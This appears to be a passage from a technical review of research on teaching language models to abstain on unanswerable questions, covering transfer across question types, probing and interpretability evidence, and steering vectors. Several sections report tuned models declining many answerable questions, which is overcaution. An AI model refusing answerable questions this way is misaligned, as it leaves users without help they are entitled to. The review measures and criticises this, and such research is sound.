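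Transfer to the multiple-choice sets was weak. After training on TimeQA-Easy, neither model identified more than 18% of the questions with no correct option. The 7B model gave the best result on MMLU, where its correct abstentions rose from 17 to 42 and its mistaken ones from 60 to 92, but even there fewer than a third of its abstentions were correct. Small models may also fail this test because they don't know the subject well enough to see that none of the options is right.

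The 1.5B model is also a poor subject for a transfer test. Its supervised version matched the reference exactly on only 1.8% of the questions in TimeQA-Easy itself. A model that always replied "No Answer" would have scored 11.2%, so the tuned model gave that exact reply to at most about one in six unanswerable questions. Most of its abstentions on SQuAD seem to reflect behavior it had before training.

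Reinforcement learning produced more abstention in domain and almost none outside it. The 1.5B model trained this way on TimeQA-Easy declined 38% of the unanswerable test questions there and 9% of the answerable ones. On SQuAD, it declined 11 unanswerable questions out of 1,531. It answered the others, including one about which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. Its answer was the Netherlands, although, according to the passage, pharmacy organisations there often use the symbol.

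The reward probably explains some of this. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and a correct abstention earned 1, while wrong answers and mistaken abstentions earned nothing. A model that could answer every answerable question perfectly would score higher on average by abstaining only when a question was more than two-thirds likely to be unanswerable. Just 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to half, the model abstained on every question in the test.

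Zhou, Jin and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalise to other domains. Their multiple-choice and reinforcement-learning results support this, but the 7B model's behaviour on SQuAD is a partial exception. It suggests that abstention carries over better when questions are unanswerable for the same reason as those in training, even if the subject is new.

Transfer may also be poor because supervised training ties abstention to wording. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) fine-tuned models to detect unanswerable questions about scenes a robot sees. A simple classifier given only the question text did as well, and words such as "who" and "design" had a disproportionate effect on the decisions. Some of the tuned models gave the same reply to a question regardless of the scene. Abstention that relies on such cues would fail when the cues changed.

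### Reinforcement learning on several kinds of question

The reward in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) penalizes abstaining on answerable questions. For these questions, the model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable question, it gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. Any response can also earn a point for using the right format.

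Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on 4,600 supervised examples, including reading comprehension, medicine and fact-checking, and then trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The main test, Abstain-Test, draws on the same collections as the supervised examples, so it can't measure how well the finished model's abstention transfers to new kinds of question.

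Two other test sets were new to Abstain-R1. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set, it declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0% before training, while mistaken abstentions rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This looks like a small but real gain, with $d'$ up from about 0.50 to 0.71. On SelfAware, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but Liang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, report no results on answerable questions. The 82.3% starting point also makes R-Tuning's results on this set less impressive, because a small instruction-tuned model now declines most of these questions without abstention training.

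An ablation by Liang and colleagues gives the most informative result on transfer between kinds of question. When they skipped the supervised stage and trained only on maths, the model declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, compared with 9.4% for the original model. Mistaken abstentions fell from 18.8% to 12.5%. This suggests that learning to notice missing conditions in maths problems can carry over to other kinds of question.

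Abstain-Test includes maths problems from the same collection as the reinforcement-learning data, so part of the gain is in-domain. The mistaken-abstention measure counts only an "I don't know" in a set format. If the refusal measure does the same, the original model's 9.4% may leave out answers that expressed doubt in other words. Separate results for each kind of question would show how far the maths training carried over.

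### Adding retrieved documents

A model that learned to abstain without documents may later be used with a search system that supplies them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They applied R-Tuning to Qwen2.5-7B with "I don't know" as the target, then asked it questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones.

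They sorted the test questions by whether the original model could answer them without documents. Their published rates imply 152 known questions and 148 unknown ones, so we can calculate the abstention rate on each group. The table also includes in-context fine-tuning, in which every training question came with irrelevant documents. The training target was the answer for known questions and an abstention for unknown ones.

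| Documents | Model | Abstained, unknown | Abstained, known | Correct / wrong, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 5% | 0% | 40% / 57% |
| None | R-Tuning | 28% | 11% | 32% / 49% |
| None | In-context fine-tuning | 17% | 4% | 40% / 49% |
| Ten irrelevant | Untrained | 37% | 36% | 11% / 53% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 76% | 68% | 8% / 20% |
| Ten irrelevant | In-context fine-tuning | 58% | 27% | 33% / 24% |
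| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Untrained | 0% | 0% | 86% / 14% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 7% | 7% | 79% / 14% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | In-context fine-tuning | 29% | 17% | 64% / 13% |

Without documents, R-Tuning taught the model to distinguish unknown questions from known ones to some extent. With ten irrelevant documents, the tuned model abstained on 76% of the unknown questions but also on 68% of the known ones. Its $d'$ fell from about 0.66 without documents to 0.24, and with so few questions in each group even 0.24 may be noise. Irrelevant documents had already made the untrained model abstain on over a third of each group, and R-Tuning roughly doubled those rates without making the model much better at telling the groups apart.

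The paper's overall accuracy score, which counts justified abstentions as correct, is misleading. With irrelevant documents, the score rose from 29.0% to 45.7% after R-Tuning, but a model that abstained on every question would have scored 49.3%.

In-context fine-tuning worked much better with irrelevant documents, since the model had practised ignoring them. But it abstained too often when a relevant document was present. It declined 23% of all the questions in this condition, and every abstention was a mistake because the document contained the answer. Its training data had never included a helpful document. R-Tuning also gave fewer correct answers in this condition, and no fewer wrong ones.

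These results seem to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that abstention learned on remembered facts carried over to questions with documents. But their test always included a passage with the answer, while Zhou, Huang and colleagues found the failure in cases where the search returns nothing useful and the model has to fall back on its own knowledge.

Preference training on documents has a similar drawback. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, Trust-Align lowered the 3B model's accuracy on all answerable questions from 49.1% to 22.7%, almost entirely because the model abstained more.

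### AbstentionBench as a test of transfer

AbstentionBench is well suited to testing transfer between kinds of unanswerable question because it sorts its questions by the reason for abstaining and includes answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues kept 17 of 82 shortlisted datasets and made three more from maths and science questions. The collection has over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios.

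| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | FalseQA |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | FreshQA |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | MoralChoice |
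| Underspecified context | The supplied text or problem lacks a key detail | SQuAD 2.0 |
| Underspecified intent | The question could mean more than one thing | SituatedQA |

None of the six kinds covers invented entities, and the scheme also leaves out questions about known facts that a particular model lacks. A study of refusal-aware tuning would have to add both.

The benchmark's best-known finding is that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on outputs of DeepSeek R1, and s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B. Recall on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy further,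 but its abstention stayed level on one maths set and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

In a second experiment that bears more directly on transfer, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then preference training raised abstention in most scenarios, although neither stage was designed only for that. In the underspecified-context scenario, however, abstention recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. A final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered abstention again. Ordinary training data can therefore raise abstention on one kind of question and lower it on another. The researchers suggest that the data contained few questions with missing context.

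The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions that the models should have declined. In the GPT 5.4 family, higher reasoning levels lowered abstention, and larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones. Across six models, abstention averaged 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing and 2.6% when it was unclear which object was meant.

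The loss from reasoning may depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) claims an improvement in its title and tests models on 500 AbstentionBench questions and on pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) trains models to tell better reasoning from worse, and reports AbstentionBench scores 4 to 7 points higher than with standard training. Increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the score by only a few points. The paper also warns that AbstentionBench puts several different problems under one yes-or-no label, which can make methods look more alike than they are.

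An average over the whole benchmark can't show transfer between kinds. In the version that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses, 13 of the subsets concern missing context and each other scenario has one to three, so a method that helped only with missing context could raise the average a good deal. The kinds also differ in difficulty. The method in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), which changes how a model answers without retraining it, had an accuracy of 17% to 42% for underspecified context and 64% to 72% for unknown answers on two of the benchmark's datasets.

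### Which kinds researchers have tested against each other

The table lists the fine-tuning experiments that come closest to testing transfer between kinds of unanswerable question. Where there are two rates, the first is for questions the model should decline and the second is for questions it should answer.

| Training | Test | Study | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | False premises | Zhang and colleagues | 87% to 97%, no answerable questions |
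| Unknown facts | Invented concepts | Zhang and colleagues | 96% to 99%, no answerable questions |
| Unknown facts | SelfAware's unanswerable questions | Zhang and colleagues | 91% to 97%, no answerable questions |
| Unknown facts | The same task with ten irrelevant documents | Zhou, Huang and colleagues | 76% and 68% |
| Answer missing from a dated document | Answer missing from a Wikipedia passage | Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 7B | 69% and 22% |
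| Answer missing from a dated document | Multiple choice without the correct option | Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 7B | 14% to 17% and 5% to 8% |
| Missing conditions in maths | Several kinds, including maths | Liang and colleagues, without the supervised stage | 65% and 13% |

Abstention rates were highest on tests with no answerable questions. On tests that also had answerable questions, a model trained on one kind of unanswerable question abstained clearly more often on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones when the test resembled the training task or included some of it.

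There is almost no direct evidence on whether abstention transfers in the reverse direction, from unanswerable questions to unknown facts. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the Trust-Align models declined somewhat more of the questions that the original models got wrong than of those the original models got right. This is at best a weak sign of transfer, because the test also supplied documents. None of these studies trained a model only on false premises, only on invented entities or only on questions that nobody can answer, and then measured what it declined elsewhere.

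A developer could train a model on FalseQA together with similar questions that have true premises, then test it on TriviaQA questions sorted by whether the model knew the answers before training. If the model declined mostly the questions it had not known, much of the labelling in refusal-aware tuning would be unnecessary, because developers could reuse one set of unanswerable questions for every new model instead of labelling known and unknown facts each time.

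## What abstention training may reuse inside the model

The reuse hypothesis is that a model learns during pretraining to represent whether it knows something, and that abstention training mainly connects this representation to the words "I don't know". *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) bases a training method on this idea. The method sorts questions by the model's own confidence, then fine-tunes the model to express that confidence consistently under three different prompts.

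If abstention training reuses a signal already inside the model, researchers should be able to find that signal before the training. Changing it should change how often the trained model abstains, and abstention learned in one domain should carry over to others exactly as far as the signal does. A model could also abstain more often without such a signal, either by refusing more questions of every kind or by learning the typical wording of the unknown questions in its training set.

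### Entity recognition in Gemma 2

The best evidence that such a signal exists before abstention training comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into a few active features, each with its own direction. These autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained to chat.

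The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then read the activations at the last token of each name and looked for features that were active on unknown names but not on known ones, or the reverse. They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four entity types, to avoid picking one that worked only for, say, films.

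The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity direction to its activations, it declined almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly fewer, and could make it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, it declined far fewer questions.

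This is good evidence of reuse, because the direction came from the base model and the habit of declining came from later training. The last experiment is the most informative because it removed a direction instead of adding one. The added directions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they may have pushed the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

These findings call for caution for several reasons. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity direction also suppresses the attention heads that fetch facts about the entity, so steering may make the model decline partly by cutting it off from what it knows. Google's chat training included examples that encourage refusals, but it also covered much else, so the study can't show which part of the training made the connection. The researchers also warn that the signal may be specific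 to recalling facts about entities. If so, it would help a model decline a question about an invented novel, but not a question about a dog's medication dose that leaves out the dog's weight.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They found a circuit, or group of connected features, that makes the model decline to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this circuit.

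Researchers could make Gemma abstain by adding a signal of unfamiliarity. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead abstains by default, and familiarity switches that default off. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that many hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the particular fact.

That would explain why GeoDe's Qwen3-8B, for example, abstained less often on false premises than on invented entities, since the names in a false premise are usually familiar. The default circuit is weaker evidence for reuse than the Gemma experiments, because Lindsey and colleagues studied a finished model, and the circuit could have existed before training or formed during it.

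### How far probes carry across six datasets

Entity recognition covers only one reason a question can be unanswerable. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents different reasons in the same way. They used two datasets for each of three reasons, and six open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, with roughly 8 to 31 billion parameters.

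- Something is missing from a maths problem. SUM contains pairs of problems that differ by a small edit, and UMWP contains word problems.
- Something is missing from the supplied text. One dataset is SQuAD 2.0. For the other, MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, the researchers replaced a needed paragraph with a similar one that lacks the answer.
- The answer is known to nobody. SelfAware includes questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", and KUQ covers the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals.

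The researchers ran each model on every question without generating an answer and recorded the activations at the last prompt token. They trained a probe on one dataset and applied it unchanged to the others. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank answerable questions as less answerable than unanswerable ones.

| Probe trained on and tested on | AUROC |
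|---|---|
| The same dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| One maths dataset, then the other | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| One passage dataset, then the other | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, in either order, at the best layer for four datasets | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| The same, at the best layer for all six datasets | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, in either order, at the best layer for all six datasets | 0.17 to 0.90 |
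| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Probes transferred well between datasets that share a ground, in every model and in both directions. Between maths and passages, transfer depended heavily on the model and layer. Adding two datasets changed which layer was best in three of the six models, and that shift took some scores from good to worse than chance. Anyone claiming that a model has one general signal for missing information would therefore need to specify where in the model it is.

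Probes trained on SelfAware were almost perfect on SelfAware and close to chance on SUM. This looks like evidence that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing". The researchers decided before the test to call the signals separate if average transfer across datasets was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this criterion, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose the layer using only the training dataset.

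### What word frequencies explain

Differences in wording may be a simpler explanation for the SelfAware result. The researchers trained a classifier that uses only how often words occur in a question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Without access to a language model's activations, it scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. Both datasets take their answerable questions from existing collections of factual questions, while their unanswerable questions were written separately, so the two groups differ in style. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the classifier still scored 0.89 to 0.91.

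A probe could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognising the style of a philosophical question, which would not help with maths. KUQ has the same flaw, so it can't serve as an independent check. The flaw is much less of a concern in the maths and passage datasets, where the word classifier scored 44 to 72 points below the probes. On the closely matched pairs in SUM and MuSiQue, it scored only 0.24 and 0.48.

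To see how much of the SelfAware signal came from wording, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each question's activations from its word frequencies, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probes on what was left. The table shows how well the retrained SelfAware probes did on SUM.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, original | SelfAware to SUM, word cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
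| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Transfer improved in all six models and passed 0.65 in three. On SelfAware itself, the probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92, so they had picked up more than wording. The remaining signal seems to have more in common with missing information than the original probes suggested, at least in the two Gemma models and the larger Qwen.

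The angles between the signals are just as hard to interpret. In the raw activations of all six models, the "nobody knows" direction was further from the directions for the other two grounds than those were from each other. After the researchers rescaled the activations to correct for directions that vary more than others, this held in none of the models, and in three the pattern reversed. They call the question unresolved, which seems right. Testing it would require "nobody knows" questions and answerable questions that match in style, and neither SelfAware nor KUQ provides them.

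A tuned model could use the same cues in a question's wording, so R-Tuning's high refusal rates on SelfAware's unanswerable questions may not come from an internal signal about what the model knows.

### Signals that don't lead to abstention

A model can represent that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on flawed maths problems from SUM. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Probes trained on activations from the models' reasoning separated answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, mostly reaching above 80% accuracy by the end.

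Part of that rise may come from the models' own text, since a probe can more easily detect that a quantity is missing once the model has written so. But the signal doesn't depend on the reasoning. Kamiński and colleagues probed one of the same models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, using activations from the prompt alone, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM.

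Liu, Liu and colleagues also tried to link the signal to abstention without changing the model's weights. They monitored the reasoning for signs that the model had recognized the flaw, then intervened to encourage it to abstain. Abstention on SUM rose least for Qwen3-14B, from 54% to 78%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. If the models had simply become more reluctant to answer, they would have lost more correct answers.

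A 2026 forum post describes a wider gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe distinguished SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The word classifier's results make the probe's accuracy less impressive. The counts in the post imply that the model abstained on about 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. Either its abstentions had little to do with whether a question had an answer, or the small model that judged the replies often misjudged them.

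Even a signal that carries over to a new domain may not produce sensible abstention there, because a developer also has to choose a threshold. Kamiński and colleagues built a gate that replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention whenever a probe, trained on other kinds of question, estimated a more than 50% chance that the question was unanswerable. In the two models where they analysed this closely, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within each dataset, the probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases.

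Overall, the gate made Qwen3.5-9B decline 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones. With the gate, the model behaved correctly on 59% of questions, counting both correct answers and justified abstentions, compared with 38% for the unmodified model and 64% for a one-line instruction to abstain. A fine-tuned model could have the same problem if training sets its abstention threshold on trivia questions, since that threshold may be wrong for medical questions even if the underlying signal works for both.

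The signal also failed to carry over from single questions to conversations. In one test, a user revealed the details of a task one turn at a time, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions gave a positive result too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, by one to two turns on average. A probe trained on conversations did much better, but only slightly outperformed a word-frequency classifier.

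### Abstention and safety refusal after training

Son and colleagues studied models after abstention training, so their results bear more directly on what the training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B with CRaFT to abstain on unknown questions, then on FalseReject, a safety dataset meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. For each original and tuned model, they compared activations on 213 matched groups of four prompts. Each group had a question that calls for abstention, one that calls for a safety refusal, and an answerable version of each.

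Son and colleagues computed the average shift in activations between each kind of refusal, safety refusals and abstentions, and its answerable counterpart. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. To test whether the two signals were interchangeable, they trained a probe to separate safety refusals from their controls and tested it on abstentions, then did the reverse. Chance performance is 0.50. Each cell in the table gives the original model's figure, then the tuned model's.

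| Model | Cosine similarity | Probe accuracy, safety refusal to abstention | Probe accuracy, abstention to safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.59 → 0.60 |

Probes trained on safety refusal also detected abstention well, but probes trained on abstention detected safety refusal not much better than chance. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend mostly on a component that both kinds share, while abstention depends more on a component of its own. For example, an abstention probe may have learned to detect fictional or unverifiable names, which a request about a real person's private information doesn't contain.

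Tuning hardly changed any of these figures, as the reuse hypothesis predicts, because training would use existing structure. But the original models were already instruction-tuned and had some training in both kinds of refusal, so the comparison doesn't show how the tuned models differ from a base model.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Son and colleagues kept a group of prompts only if all six models, original and tuned, declined both prompts that called for refusal and answered both controls, so the set leaves out every question on which the training changed the model's behavior. On TriviaQA, the training raised abstention from 17% to 30% for Llama, from 25% to 44% for Qwen and from 12% to 24% for Gemma. The activations for those extra abstentions would be more informative about reuse than those for the 213 groups.

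The researchers also added the two directions to the models' activations, which generally made the models decline more answerable prompts, with the largest effect in Llama. Itai and colleagues point out that these tests only added directions on prompts the models would otherwise answer. The tests show that the directions can cause refusal, but not that a tuned model needs them to abstain.

### Where training fails because the signal is weak

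The third prediction is that learned abstention should not extend to cases where the signal is absent. The closest test is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true.

Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers into two types. An associated hallucination draws on a real link between the subject and the wrong answer. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. An unassociated hallucination has no such link, as when a model guesses a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, a person it has no information about.

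To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Methods that detect hallucinations from internal signals worked well on Llama's unassociated errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but poorly on its associated ones, at 0.48 to 0.69. Refusal training followed the same pattern. The researchers trained one version of the model to decline the unassociated errors and another to decline the associated ones, and trained both to keep their correct answers. The first version declined 82% of its target errors, and the second only 33%.

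This supports the hypothesis better than any probe result, because it measures what the training achieved as well as what the activations contain. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' account of static conflict between questions with similar activations.

However, the 82% and 33% are refusal rates on errors, so judging how selectively the two versions refused also requires their refusal rates on correct answers. The researchers' definitions of the two types also guarantee some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers. They acknowledge this, and found the same similarity when they disturbed parts of the model that played no role in the labelling.

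The limit matters most for well-known subjects. Among subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, only about 1% of the model's errors were associated. Among the most viewed, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were of the type that training can barely affect. A user who asks mostly about famous people would benefit less from abstention training than results on obscure trivia suggest.

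### Losing abstention after learning new facts

If abstention depends on a link between an internal signal and a reply, further training could break the link or damage the signal. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on new facts until the models could repeat them almost perfectly. Two of the three datasets, PISTOL and TOFU, contain made-up facts, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025. Before this training, both models had abstained appropriately on unfamiliar questions.

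The table shows how often human judges found that the model had acknowledged its ignorance on questions with no verifiable answer. Each cell gives the figures for PISTOL, TOFU and the news dataset, in that order.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 1% / 2% / 0% | 5% / 19% / 7% |
| Mixing in other data during training | 81% / 49% / 65% | 64% / 73% / 78% |
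| SEAT | 95% / 98% / 98% | 100% / 99% / 100% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models no longer abstained at all. Llama had originally responded that it had no information about Kevin Farrell's announcement on 21 April 2025 that Pope Francis had died. After training on the made-up facts in PISTOL, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

SEAT, the researchers' own method, updates only a randomly chosen minority of the model's weights and freezes the rest. It also copies each training example, replaces the subject's name with an invented one, and penalizes the model if its predictions on the copy differ from the original model's. The researchers stress that this needs no abstention data. But the original models were selected because they abstain on invented names, so the penalty effectively trains the new model to keep abstaining on them.

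Shen and colleagues explain the loss by movement in the activations. They show that

$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \le L\,\lVert W_U \rVert\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(Q) - h_{\theta_0}(Q) \rVert$$

Here $A$ is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions it should decline, $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its weights before and after fine-tuning, and $h(Q)$ is its final activation on question $Q$. The matrix $W_U$ turns activations into scores for the next token, and $L$ limits how sharply the tendency to abstain can change with those scores. Abstention therefore can't change much unless the activations do, though the activations can change a lot without affecting abstention. The same bound would hold for any other behavior that depends smoothly on the scores, so it doesn't identify a signal for knowledge.

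To examine the signal itself, the researchers found the directions along which activations on unverifiable questions vary most and plotted activations on other questions along them. Before fine-tuning, questions about familiar facts and questions about made-up ones formed separate groups. After fine-tuning on PISTOL, the groups overlapped. The plot suggests that training had destroyed the signal and not just its link to "I don't know".

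Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, came to the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to abstain on questions it couldn't answer. A probe trained on the model's activations before this fine-tuning still separated FalseQA's answerable and unanswerable questions afterward. Refusal-aware training then substantially restored the model's abstention within 60 updates. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express its ignorance but not its ability to recognize it.

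The two findings may be compatible. A plot shows only a few directions in the activations, while a probe can use any direction, so a signal could survive training without appearing in the plot. The training data also differed, and memorising made-up facts about invented entities could plausibly damage a signal for unfamiliar names more than practising questions about real ones. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models.

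The quick recovery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can learn to refuse nearly everything in a few updates without using any knowledge signal. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score for abstention and the difference between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. If the two groups are the same size, as the published scores suggest, both refusal rates can be calculated from these figures. On FalseQA, refusal-aware training raised refusals from about 50% to 86% of the unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% of the answerable ones. The separation between the two groups, $d'$, only rose from about 0.6 to 0.7. On questions about invented concepts, the tuned model refused about 98% of the unanswerable questions and 89% of the answerable ones.

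Their own method, which restores selected neurons to their values from before the fine-tuning, did better on invented concepts. The restored model refused about 82% of the unanswerable questions and 46% of the answerable ones. Since the restored values came from a model that abstained more selectively, this is modest evidence that some of the original mechanism was still usable. On FalseQA, the restored model's $d'$ was only about 0.7.

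### The missing experiment

The Gemma experiments come closest to showing reuse, but they concern general chat training rather than abstention training specifically. Cheang and colleagues show that abstention training works poorly where the activations overlap, but they don't show that the training uses the signal a probe finds. The other probe results show only correlations between activations and answerability.

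Instruction tuning may also create abstention that has little to do with knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstained on 34.5% of answerable questions when the options included "Unknown". The researchers attribute most of this to instruction tuning, which seems to teach models that "Unknown" is often acceptable when it is an option and the question takes some reasoning. The models still chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct, so a rule like this can operate alongside a real signal of when to abstain.

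Few researchers have tracked how abstention develops during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says that little research has explored how training data shape abstention during realistic fine-tuning. The following experiment could test the reuse hypothesis directly.

1. Start with a base model that has had no chat or abstention training. For each subject and each ground of unanswerability, collect questions the model should answer and questions it should decline, matched in wording. Train a probe on one set and record how well it separates the others.
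2. Fine-tune the model to abstain on unknown questions from that one set. Train a second copy with the same number of abstention targets assigned at random, as Kang and colleagues did.
3. Measure abstention on both groups of questions in every other set. If training reuses the signal, $d'$ should be high where the probe carried over and low where it didn't. If training only made the model more reluctant, abstention should rise on both groups everywhere, as it should in the second copy.
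4. Remove the probe's direction from the tuned model's activations and test it again. If the model depends on the signal, it should abstain less on unknown questions in every domain to which abstention had carried over, and removing random directions should have little effect.

The third step alone would not be enough, since the probe and the tuned model could both do well on the same sets just because those sets were easier. Son and colleagues' results imply that removing an abstention direction could affect safety refusals, so the researchers would have to measure those as well. They would also need to train several copies, because a difference in $d'$ of a few tenths could otherwise be noise.

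If abstention tracked the signal, developers could use a probe that takes little compute to predict where a tuned model's abstention would still work, and label more training questions only where the probe failed. Otherwise, they would have to test the tuned model in each domain.

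## Building a steering vector for abstention and testing its reach

A developer can build a steering vector for abstention from a small set of contrasting prompts, whereas refusal-aware instruction tuning needs thousands of labelled questions. Unlike tuning, the vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer can switch it off or reverse it at any time. If a model represents its reasons for abstaining similarly in every subject, a vector built from one set of questions should also work on questions from other subjects.

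### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The procedure that Itai and colleagues use is typical.

1. Choose two sets of prompts, $D^+$, which the model should decline, and $D^-$, which it should answer.
2. Run the model on every prompt $q$ and record the activation $x^{(\ell)}(q)$ at one layer $\ell$ and one token position, usually the last token of the prompt.
3. Average the activations within each set and subtract one average from the other.
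4. Divide the difference by its length, which leaves a direction of length 1.
5. While the model processes a new question, add that direction at layer $\ell$ with a chosen strength $m$.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{q \in D^+} x^{(\ell)}(q) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{q \in D^-} x^{(\ell)}(q) \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} \qquad x' = x + m\,\hat r$$

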